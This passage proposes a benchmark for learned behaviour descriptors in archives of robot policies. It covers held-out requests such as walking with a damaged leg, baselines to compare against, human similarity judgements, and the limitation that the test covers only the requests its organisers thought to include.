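After the search, the organisers would reveal requests that the methods' developers had not seen, such as walking with a damaged leg, reaching a new place or keeping away from a fragile object. For each request, the user could test a fixed number of policies from the archive, say ten. The main score would be the share of requests that at least one of those policies meets. Some requests should involve hazards that were rare during the search, and some of the sensor data should be irrelevant, such as images of a flickering screen.

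The comparison would need several baselines: a single robust policy, an archive with a random descriptor, and archives with descriptors designed by different experts. If the single policy met eight requests out of ten and the archive with the learned descriptor met nine, the descriptor could account for at most one of the nine. People could also judge which behaviours are alike, using examples from the start and end of the search. Comparing their judgements with the descriptor's groupings would show whether the descriptor becomes less accurate as behaviour changes.

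The organisers would still have to decide which requests to include, so the test could only show that a descriptor is right for that range of uses. If none of them thought of the vase, the test would not penalise a descriptor that ignored it. But listing things a robot might have to do is often easier than saying which measurements distinguish the policies that can do them.
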